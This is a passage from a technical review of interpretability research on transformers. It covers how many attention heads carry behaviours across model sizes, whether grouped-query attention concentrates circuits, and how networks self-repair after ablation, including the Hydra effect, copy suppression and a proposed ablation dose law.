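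The result for dynamics supports Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions. Huang and colleagues attribute the result for weights partly to how much training had to change them. A network can solve an easy task with little change to its random starting features, but a hard task requires it to learn new ones. The weights of networks with different starting points therefore change more on a hard task and end up more different. When the researchers strengthened this feature learning without changing the task, dynamics again became more alike and weights more different.

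Separately, as network size increased from 64 to 128 to 256 units, networks of the same size were more alike in dynamics, weights and behaviour on all four tasks. A finer series from 32 to 512 units on the memory task showed the same trend in dynamics and weights. Wider networks normally do less feature learning, so Huang and colleagues adjusted the training to keep it about constant. Without the adjustment the trend mostly held, but on the memory task feature learning collapsed in the widest networks and their dynamics differed more from one network to another.

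The finding about size and weights is weaker than it looks. To compare networks of different widths, Huang and colleagues divided the distance between two weight matrices by the number of entries, *n*². The undivided distance between two random matrices with entries of typical size *s* is proportional to *ns*, so the divided distance is proportional to *s*/*n*. In the adjusted set-up, *s* starts out proportional to √*n*, so the measure falls as 1/√*n*. The measured distance between two untrained networks with 256 units would therefore be about half that between two with 64 units. The measure of behaviour does not have this problem, and neither does the comparison of easy and hard tasks, which used networks of one size.

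The study measured variation between individuals, which provides little evidence about alternatives within one network. Wide networks might resemble each other because each contains the same set of alternatives. Similarity among trained networks also does not mean that few solutions exist. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that penalizes a new network if the activity of earlier ones predicts its own. Networks trained this way solved standard tasks without the stable states that networks usually use to hold information. Ordinary training had not found these solutions, though it does sometimes find more than one solution to a task. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task developed several different internal structures.

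### Where the analogy fails

Ringo's argument does not apply to transformers, because connecting distant parts takes no more resources than connecting nearby ones. The residual stream carries information from layer 2 to layer 40 as easily as to layer 3. Training often penalizes large weights, but the penalty does not depend on how far apart two parts are. Larger transformers may still become more specialized, but it would be for a different reason.

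Most transformers are also trained only to predict well when intact, whereas natural selection can favour organisms that keep working when cells die or genes mutate. Training with dropout is an exception, but self-repair, in which the rest of a network offsets part of the damage from an ablation, also occurs in models trained without dropout.

Degeneracy may arise without such pressure, so the lack of it is a weaker objection than it seems. Whitacre and Bender think organisms probably acquire much of their degeneracy passively, for instance when copies of a gene diverge or different parts come to do similar things. Something comparable could happen in training, where many attention heads start from random weights and learn from the same errors. Edelman and Gally also pointed out that engineers avoid overlapping functions by giving each component one job. Nobody assigns jobs to attention heads,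 so in this respect a trained network is more like an organism than an engineered machine.

Applying networked buffering to transformers raises a more specific difficulty. The simulated proteins could keep readjusting until they made up a shortfall. A transformer with fixed weights runs through its layers only once per prediction, so only parts downstream of the ablated one can respond, and only to changes in their inputs. If a head in the last layer is ablated, almost nothing comes after it that could compensate.

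### Predictions for transformers

These arguments give several predictions for models that share a design and training data but differ in size:

1. If degeneracy rises with size, the damage from removing a group of heads together should exceed the sum of the damage from removing each alone, by a margin that grows with the model. A margin that stays the same or shrinks, as a share of the joint damage, would count against this.
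2. If networks buffer damage as Whitacre and Bender describe, much of the recovery after an ablation should come from parts that do not share the ablated part's function. Researchers could hold those parts at the outputs they had in the intact model. If the recovery is just as large, the compensation is local and the prediction fails.
3. If wiring costs are what make large systems specialize, larger transformers should specialize more only when training penalizes connections. An equal increase without any penalty would refute this.
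4. If the results of Huang and colleagues extend to transformers, larger models trained from different random weights should compute their answers in more similar ways, with feature learning held constant. Equal or greater variation among the larger models would count against it.
5. If the alternatives inside a model are degenerate, heads that can replace each other on one task should behave differently on other inputs. Heads that match across a wide range of inputs would be evidence of redundancy instead.

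## How many parts carry a behaviour in small and large models

Researchers can test whether larger models use more parts for the same behaviour by counting the parts in models of several sizes that can all do the same task.

### Early counts

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from knowing the right answer to naming its letter. They measured how much each attention head and MLP layer directly raised the score of the right letter above the average for A, B, C and D. Across 128 questions, 32 of the model's 5,120 heads and 13 of its 80 MLP layers supplied 80% of the positive effect. When they copied the activity of these 45 parts from a run on one question into a run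 on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

Less than 1% of the heads in Chinchilla, a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, did most of the final step of writing the answer's letter. But these heads rely on earlier heads and many MLP layers, which Lieberum and colleagues explored less fully. They also couldn't compare model sizes, because the versions of Chinchilla with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose letters at chance level (25% and 26% correct, against 68% for the large model).

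Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared circuits in models of different sizes. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text in the same order, in versions with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The four tasks were IOI, choosing a pronoun to match a name, completing a date with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They used a gradient-based method to estimate the importance of every connection between parts, then looked for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

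Larger models tended to have larger circuits on all four tasks. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLP layers in the circuit was 0.9 for dates, 0.72 for IOI and for verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. The larger circuits seemed to work in much the same way as the smaller ones. Name movers and S-inhibition heads did the IOI task in every model from 160 million parameters up, although the smallest of these models did it without one type of head that detects repeated names.

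Most of these correlations are weak evidence on their own. Pythia has only six sizes in this range. With six points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and only the one for dates does. The counts are also averaged over all of training, including early stages when, according to Tigges and colleagues, circuits generally mean little. More fundamentally, the counts are not adjusted for the total number of heads in each model.

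### Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh added a second family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, to separate the effect of size from that of the attention layers' design. Pythia uses standard attention, in which every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values to save memory. If a layer has *h* heads but only *k* sets of keys and values, each set serves *h*/*k* heads. Head *i*, in group *g*, then computes

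softmax(*Q*ᵢ*K*ᵍᵀ / √*d*) *V*ᵍ,

where *d* is the width of a head. Only the query *Q*ᵢ belongs to that head alone. Most of the leading deployed models use this design or something like it, so if it concentrates circuits, they may be easier to study than researchers expect.

Venkatesh tested IOI, factual recall (completing "The capital of France is") and induction, in which A is followed by B earlier in the text and the model must predict B when A appears again. For each task, he removed heads one at a time, most important first, until performance fell by 80%. The table gives the number of heads removed. For factual recall, it gives separate results for all the facts each model could recall and for the facts that every model in its family could recall.

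| Model | Total heads | IOI | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The families clearly differ, but size seems to matter too. On the facts each Pythia model knows, the number of parts falls from 135 to 4 as the models grow, which puts Pythia-6.9B's count not far from Qwen2.5-7B's. On induction, the larger models in both families have higher counts. Using a different set of facts changes Pythia-6.9B's count from 4 to 93.

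The figure of 135 is odd, because Pythia-160M has only 144 heads. With 134 of them removed, the model still kept more than a fifth of its original accuracy. Its correct answers probably depend little on attention heads and more on the MLP layers, where earlier research located many stored facts. If so, the figure is a poor measure of how widely the circuit is spread.

### Count and share

Pythia's induction circuit grows from 22 of 384 attention heads at 1.4 billion parameters to 28 of 1,024 at 6.9 billion, so its share of all heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%. Venkatesh concludes from the higher count that the circuit becomes more distributed with size, but measured by share it becomes more concentrated.

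The count and the share will often move in opposite directions like this. Let *n* be the number of heads in the circuit and *N* the number in the model, and suppose that *n* grows in proportion to *N*^α. As *N* grows, the count rises if α is above 0, and the share *n*/*N* falls if α is below 1. For any α between 0 and 1, the function therefore appears to spread out by count but to become more localized by share. For Pythia's induction circuit, α = log(28/22) / log(1,024/384), which is about 0.25. The count is a better guide to the work needed to find and explain the parts, while the share gives the chance that damage to a random head will hit the circuit.

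*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of retrieval heads in six Pythia models, though its main subject is how far a network makes up for damage. On each IOI sentence, a head scored half a point if its strongest attention from the end of the sentence went to the right name and the model predicted that name. It scored another half if its strongest attention from the second mention of the subject went to the first. Heads with an average score of at least 0.1 counted as retrieval heads. The totals and shares below follow from the models' published designs.

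| Model | Total heads | Retrieval heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 98 | 26% |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 27 | 21% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 105 | 27% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 283 | 28% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 266 | 26% |
| Pythia-12B | 1,440 | 389 | 27% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of retrieval heads quadruples while their share of all heads hardly changes, so α is about 1. The number of retrieval heads in this family seems to follow the total number of heads its designers chose, not the number of parameters. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M but only a third as many heads, and it has far fewer retrieval heads. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same total number of heads, as do Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, and the retrieval head counts are close within each pair.

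Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, counted connections instead of heads and found that the circuit for copying had more connections in a 1.4B model than in a 70M one, but made up a smaller share of the total. They tested five Pythia models on sequences of random words in which a five-word passage recurs and the model has to supply the word that followed it the first time. Their algorithm went through the connections between parts and deleted each one whose loss changed the output by less than a set threshold. On average, the remaining circuit had about 409 of 1,324 possible connections (30.9%) in the 70M model and about 2,256 of 80,581 (2.8%) in the 1.4B model.

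The growth in the number of possible connections could account for most of the fall in the circuit's share of them. Nearly every part can feed every later part, so the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. Between these two models, the number of heads rises 8-fold, from 48 to 384, and the number of possible connections rises 61-fold. If the circuit's heads also increased 8-fold and each kept the same number of connections, the circuit would make up the same share of heads as before, but its share of connections would fall from 30.9% to about 4%. Makou and colleagues found 4.4% in the 410M model and 2.8% in the 1.4B model, both of which have 384 heads.

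Even the difference between those two models may come from the method. Makou and colleagues chose a threshold for each model separately, and the 1.4B model's was one step looser. They report that a single step changes a circuit's size by a factor of two to three, which is more than the factor of 1.6 between the two circuits. The circuit found with the looser threshold also reproduced its model's output less closely.

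Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, counted induction heads in five models with 124 million to about 1 billion active parameters. A head was counted if it gave the token to be copied at least 50 times as much attention as it would if it spread its attention evenly. Zeroing these heads together nearly abolished induction in every model. Xu found 3 to 6 among the 144 heads of a GPT-2-style model, 11 of 384 in Pythia-410M, 3 of 128 in Pythia-1B, 3 of 256 in OLMo 1B, and 4 of 256 in OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. The count shows no trend with size across the five models. The smaller Pythia model has more heads in total and more induction heads than the larger one, which is the same pattern as for the retrieval heads.

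These small numbers depend heavily on the cut-off. Pythia-1B has 3 induction heads with a cut-off of 50 times even attention, 6 with 30 times and 11 with 10 times, and removing them cut accuracy by 94%, 99% and 100% respectively. Xu also trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random weights, and the number of heads selected for one retrieval task ranged from 4 to 6. A difference of one or two heads between models of different sizes could therefore easily arise by chance.

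The intact models were also bad at Xu's induction task, predicting the right token 1% to 5% of the time, except for the GPT-2-style model, which reached 16%. When Xu removed random heads from the relevant layers of Pythia-1B as a control, accuracy often rose. It averaged 8% over eight random choices of heads, compared with 4% in the intact model, and reached 36% with another choice. When accuracy is this low, an ablation can evidently have large effects unrelated to removing a circuit.

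Induction looks equally concentrated at every model size when measured by directions in the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of all the heads to find a two-dimensional subspace that many of them rely on. Deleting it removed 82% to 96% of induction ability in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Many heads can share such a subspace, so the number of heads involved could still rise with model size.

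### Two answers for one model

For IOI in Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues count 266 retrieval heads, but Venkatesh did 80% of the possible damage by removing only three heads. The numbers differ partly because Gupta and colleagues selected heads by where they attend, while Venkatesh selected them by the damage their removal causes. Many of the 266 may therefore contribute very little to the answer.

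The two studies also differ on how well the model does the task. Gupta and colleagues report an average logit difference of 3.95, or odds of about 52 to 1 in favour of the right name. Venkatesh reports 0.546, or odds of less than 2 to 1. The sentences came from different sources, but that alone does not explain such a large gap.

A low starting point can make a circuit look small. In Venkatesh's experiment, 80% damage is a fall of 0.44 logits, and the top head alone accounts for 0.25. Starting from 3.95 logits, an 80% fall is about 3.2 logits, which would take 13 heads if each contributed 0.25 and the losses added up.

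Findings on induction conflict in a similar way. Venkatesh found no measurable induction in Pythia-160M, whereas Xu found a little, and removing two heads cut the model's accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%.

### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

Venkatesh attributes the gap between Pythia and Qwen2.5 to grouped-query attention, but acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, training method and tokenization. The prompts for factual recall also differed, with Qwen2.5 models given questions to answer and Pythia models given sentences to complete.

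Model families can differ a good deal even when they share an attention design. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a 2026 study of 1B-class models, compared how Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE perform IOI. All three use standard attention, but the type of attention pattern that mattered most for the task differed among them. A circuit can also be small in a model whose heads don't share keys and values. In Xu's experiments, removing two heads from OLMo 1B cut induction accuracy from 1% to 0.05%.

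Each removal also silences more heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Venkatesh ablated heads by zeroing their values, which groups of heads share in Qwen2.5, so one removal silences six heads in the 1.5B model and seven in the 7B model. The six removals that broke induction could therefore have silenced up to 36 heads in the 1.5B model and 42 in the 7B model, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Counted this way, the Qwen2.5 circuits may be no more concentrated than the Pythia ones.

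The bottleneck's location is another reason for doubt. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive removal for both IOI and factual recall was in layer 0, the first layer, on which all later processing depends. Damage there could disrupt the model's handling of text in general without revealing a circuit for either task, which would explain why two such different tasks have the same bottleneck.

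In one training run of Xu's 51-million-parameter model, four heads in layer 0 carried the retrieval task, and removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. Removing all 16 heads in the layer cut it to 13%. But the loss on ordinary text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose from 1.71 to only 1.82 when the four heads were removed, and to 3.96 when all 16 were. A researcher who measured only task accuracy could not have told the specific effect from the general damage.

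Other research suggests that attention in early layers has a general role. In a small transformer, *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) found that every head in layer 0 became critical by the end of training, and attributed this to the heads' role in reading the input. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) found that information from earlier tokens matters far more in a model's lower layers than in its upper ones.

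Venkatesh's controls do not rule out the possibility that the removals damaged the model generally. For IOI, the controls removed random heads from the middle layers, which did no harm. A better control would be to remove other keys and values in layer 0 and measure how well the damaged model still predicts ordinary text.

A different analysis of nearly the same model found no such bottleneck. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) looked for IOI circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the version of the 1.5B model trained to follow instructions. Together, the circuits for five examples included 18 heads and MLP layers. Only one head was in all five circuits, and it was in layer 25 of 28. If a single head in layer 0 carried the task, it should also have been in all five.

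Venkatesh's account of factual recall is also inconsistent. It gives the number of removals for Qwen2.5-0.5B as one in some places and eight in another. It also attributes the same loss of accuracy in the larger models sometimes to one set of keys and values in layer 0 and sometimes to the whole layer. If eight is correct, the circuit became more concentrated between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters without any change in attention design. The layer 0 ablations also suggest this, since accuracy fell by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. Venkatesh describes the change as a sharp transition, which makes size part of the explanation.

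### Matched models

Venkatesh says the decisive experiment would be to train matched models with and without grouped-query attention. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment that counts the parts of circuits. The closest study is *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* by Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), which varied the number and width of heads. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on the same data, dividing the same number of attention weights into 16, 8 or 4 heads in each layer that can attend to the whole text. All the models used grouped-query attention, with four heads to each set of keys and values, so the study cannot show the effect of sharing keys and values.

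Tokui and colleagues then counted the heads that pick out a piece of information planted in a long text. Averaged over three training runs, there were 7.0 such heads out of 96, 8.3 out of 48 and 6.3 out of 24. The count stayed roughly constant while the share rose from 7% to 26%, so α was close to 0, not 1 as in the Pythia models. Dividing the same weights into fewer heads can therefore more than triple a circuit's share of heads without changing the size of the model.

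Comparisons of existing models give little sign that grouped-query attention reduces the number of heads involved in a behaviour. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that 3% to 6% of heads retrieve information from long texts, in models with very different numbers of heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports 4% to 9% across four models, with and without grouped-query attention. In the models with grouped-query attention, the retrieval heads were spread across the groups. If sharing keys and values concentrated a function, one would expect these heads to cluster in a few groups.

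Some evidence does favour Venkatesh's explanation. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a small model in which all the heads in a layer derive their keys and values from one compressed vector. All five of its induction heads were in layer 12, whereas earlier research on standard attention had found them in several layers. The paper suggests that the shared vector makes it efficient for induction heads to be in the same layer. But five heads out of 192 is 2.6%, well within the range of Xu's counts for models with standard attention. Sharing the vector may therefore affect where induction heads are more than how many a model uses.

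## What the rest of the network does after an ablation

Many of the head counts for Pythia and Qwen2.5 came from removing heads and measuring how far performance fell. That drop measures a head's contribution only if the rest of the network behaves as it did before, and in transformers it often doesn't. Self-repair can offset much of the loss, as it did in GPT-2 small when the backup name movers took over the function of the ablated name movers.

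A head's direct effect, *DE*, is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later parts. If no later part responded to an ablation, the logit would change by exactly the change in *DE*. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define

self-repair = Δlogit − Δ*DE*.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, and a researcher replaces its output with one from unrelated text. The direct effect drops to about zero, so Δ*DE* is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. That 0.3 could come from a later head that starts performing the same function, from a later component that stops counteracting the lost signal, or from a rescaling of everything that remains. Only the first would be degeneracy in the biologists' sense.

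### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured the direct effect of every layer before and after. For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct effect would have done alone. They had expected it to do at least as much, since an ablation might also break later parts of the network.

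Part of the explanation was that another attention layer contributed more. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 raise the answer's score by more than before, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

In the intact model, the late MLP layers often lower the score of the most likely answer. They lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. Attention and MLP layers compensated most for ablations in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. After ablations in earlier layers, more of the compensation came from attention. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP layers lowering the answer's score less than before.

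This version of Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause, is not necessary for it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that tolerate such failures.

They describe the two responses with a toy model. An early part outputs *x*, which normally equals *u*. A later part outputs *f*, and the total is *y* = *x* + *f*. In what they call erasure, *f* = −*x*, so *y* is always 0. In repair, *f* is 0 when *x* = *u* and *u* otherwise, so *y* is *u* with or without the early part. Removing the early part leaves the total unchanged in both cases, but the later part replaces the lost output only in repair.

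### A head that suppresses copying

In GPT-2 small, attention head 7 in layer 10 performs erasure. It is one of the two heads that lower the score of the right name in the IOI task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what it does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", a word that has already occurred. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does, they preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. The head may help prevent overconfidence, since removing its direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

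On the IOI task, the name movers copy "Mary", so this head suppresses it. When the name movers are ablated, the head has little to suppress, and the score of "Mary" recovers somewhat. McDougall and colleagues call this head and the other one like it negative heads, and attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to them.

Backup heads also contributed, and they work in the opposite way:

| | Attention to a name while the name movers copy it | Effect on the score of a name it attends to |
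|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Higher | Lowers it |
| Backup head | Lower | Raises it |

Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and the backup heads attend more to it. Both changes help the right answer. It is less clear what controls the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' signal that directly promotes the right name, and most backup heads responded much as before, so some other information in the signal must affect them.

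### Repair on ordinary text

These studies used narrow sets of prompts, but Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text in several model families, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model made up for part of the lost effect, which is called self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the lost effect, and the model predicted the token better without the head.

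Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. The cause is the final normalization, a step that divides the residual stream by a factor *S* proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the new factor *S*′ is smaller than *S* and everything that remains counts for more:

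Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · Δ*DE*.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of that, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% rescaling makes up for more than half the loss, without any other component taking over the head's role. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough.

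Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual MLP neurons. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a neuron that takes the head's output as input adds −0.7*x*, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. In more than 40% of cases, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's final MLP layer offset at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanistic explanation.

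### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that it does have one, and that earlier studies missed it because they did not control how much of a signal they removed. An ablation sets a part's activity to a value that may remove some or all of the signal, or even reverse it.

The study used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model classified statements as true or false. The researchers paired every true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs it classified correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured each verdict by its margin, the score for the right verdict minus the score for the wrong one.

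In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two neurons that they call the core. Giving these neurons the activity they have on the paired statement cut the margin by 53% to 57%, and they conclude that the core carries more than half of the effect. That estimate is generous, because swapping neurons that fully determined the verdict would reverse the margin, a cut of 200%. On that scale the core accounts for a little over a quarter of the effect, which is still a remarkable share for one or two neurons.

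The dose λ describes how much of the core's normal signal remains. Let *a* be a core neuron's activity on a statement and *a*′ its activity on the paired one. Their midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2 and their difference is Δ = *a*′ − *a*. Setting the neuron to a value *v* gives the dose

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

At λ = 1, the neuron has its normal activity. At λ = 0, its activity is at the midpoint and carries no information about which statement the model was given. At λ = −1, its activity carries the signal of the opposite statement.

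Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation then gives λ = −2 for the true statement and λ = 2 for the false one. It doubles the signal in both cases and also reverses it for the true statement, although a researcher might describe both as removing the neuron.

Mean ablation comes closer to λ = 0 on average, but a pair whose two activities are similar can receive a very large dose. Ahmad and colleagues observed doses of up to 5.1 in absolute value. Resampling from the same task gives a dose near 1 if the other prompt has the same answer and near −1 if it has the opposite one. Repeated ablations of a single neuron can therefore give quite different doses, and later parts would respond erratically even if they followed an exact rule. This could account for some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

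### The dose law

To measure a later part's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to that dose, replaced the later part's activity with its value on the paired statement, and recorded how far the margin fell. They ran the paired statement with its own core at the corresponding dose. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution approximately follows a straight line:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ.

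The term "own" is the part's contribution when the core carries no signal, so it must depend on information from elsewhere in the network. The slope γ measures how strongly the core's signal changes the contribution, so the part contributes own + γ in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues call a part a relay if γ is positive, since it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative.

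For example, a neuron in Mistral's last layer has own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. In the intact model it contributes −0.79, which counts against the right verdict. Removing the core's signal roughly halves this contribution, to −0.39, and reversing the signal brings it to about zero. The neuron never takes over the core's function, but because its opposition weakens, removing the core's signal reduces the model's support for the right verdict by 0.40 less than it otherwise would.

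Other counterweights start to support the right verdict, mostly when λ is below 0. The core then pushes toward the wrong verdict, so a part that opposes the core pushes toward the right one. An ordinary ablation gives the core the same value on true and false statements, so it can remove the difference between them but cannot consistently reverse it.

Ahmad and colleagues looked for later parts whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They found mostly MLP neurons, along with single directions in the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers. Of the 81 parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The slope was generally steeper when the weights a part uses to read the residual stream more closely matched the direction in which the core writes (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82,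 depending on the model). The match did not predict whether the slope was positive or negative.

Ahmad and colleagues then tested the law on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using two of the name movers as the core. Of the circuit's ten heads in later layers, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. These were five backup name movers, a name mover in the next layer, and the main copy-suppressing head. The copy-suppressing head had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by a backup name mover at −0.13. They infer that the well-known backup behaviour is the release of a coupling that was already active in the intact model.

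### Where the law holds

The law applies only from λ = −1 to λ = 1, the range between the core's activity on one statement and its activity on the other. Beyond that, the response flattens, and only 10 of the 68 parts stay on their lines. Standard ablations often fall outside this range. Mean ablation of the two IOI name movers did so in 8% of pairs for one and 40% for the other, so the law cannot predict the response in those pairs.

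The evidence for a straight line is also limited. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contribution at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance there, depending on the model. But the new doses lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth response would be fairly predictable. A curve through the three fitted points also did better than the line. The curvature was slight, so the line is a good approximation, but the test does not show that the relationship is linear.

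Apart from IOI, the study covered one task with a one-word answer. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may hold only for parts selected for their connection with words about truth.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalization could explain at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, compared with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda report for ablated heads. The two results are compatible because deleting a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas swapping in the opposite signal need not.

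### Backup or counterweight?

A head that writes "Mary" once the name movers are gone performs their function, so it can count as degenerate. Normalization and neurons that merely stop opposing "Mary" also make the network robust, but they do so without performing that function, much as a thermostat can keep a room's temperature steady without a second heater.

A negative slope does not distinguish a backup from a part that only reduces its opposition, as the toy model from McGrath and colleagues shows. With *u* = 1 and *x* equal to the dose λ, erasure is *E*(λ) = −λ, so own = 0 and γ = −1. Repair jumps from 0 to 1 in the toy model, but the line *E*(λ) = 1 − λ gives the same values in the intact model and after the signal is gone. Its slope is also −1, but its own term is 1. Ahmad and colleagues would call both parts counterweights, but the own term distinguishes the erasure part, which never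 does the lost job, from the repair part, which does all of it.

A part with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the intact model and 0.5 once the core's signal is gone. The part could always contribute 0.5 from other information, but the core's signal was cancelling that contribution. It would therefore look dormant before the ablation and like a newly recruited backup afterwards. The two accounts are compatible, since the negative slope describes how the part comes to act as a backup.

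Ahmad and colleagues measured a very similar case. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, averaged over true and false statements, so its contribution rises from 0.002 in the intact model to 0.095 when the signal is removed.

Few of the other parts look like this. Of the 52 with negative slopes, 33 have a fitted own term that is zero or negative, so they still do not support the right verdict after the signal disappears. The term is positive in the other 19, but 12 of those are in Llama, where it never exceeds 0.006. Most of the compensation on the true-or-false task was therefore reduced opposition, and only a little was degeneracy.

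The IOI task has better evidence of genuine backups. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers copy names on some ordinary text even when the model is intact. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the heads also began copying names on the IOI task. The backup heads can therefore copy names on this task, but something that happens between the name movers' input and their own normally prevents it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) also report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the logit difference drops sharply if the backup heads are held at their original outputs after the name movers are removed. This behaviour fits both a positive own term with a negative slope and the biological definition of degeneracy.

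Even in this case, degeneracy accounts for only part of the self-repair. The negative heads account for 39% of it, which leaves at most 61% for backups. The slopes that Ahmad and colleagues measured suggest a smaller share for backups, since the copy-suppressing head has 0.89 of the seven heads' combined 1.25, or 71%. The 39% and 71% are not strictly comparable, because McDougall and colleagues counted only direct effects on the logits, while the slopes include effects that pass through other heads and can overlap.

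Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain such backups with an "iterative inference" hypothesis, in which each layer revises a draft of the answer in the residual stream. Several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it also leaves a signal that the job is done. If that head is ablated, the signal is absent and a later head does the job. The model would then have backups without having been trained to withstand damage. However, Rushing and Nanda noticed no self-repair for induction heads or for heads that record the previous token, so the hypothesis probably does not cover every function.

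A part might also be truly dormant and switch on only when a signal fails. Ablation alone would not distinguish such a switch from a part whose contribution changes linearly with the signal, because the two can match both in the intact model and after the signal is gone. An intermediate dose could distinguish them. At λ = 0.5, the part with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 would already contribute 0.25, while a switch might still contribute nothing. In GPT-2 small, the IOI heads' contributions at the intermediate doses were close to the fitted lines, with only 2 of 40 averages more than two standard errors away. This is evidence against switches among those heads, but Ahmad and colleagues do not rule them out elsewhere.

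## Whether larger models withstand damage better

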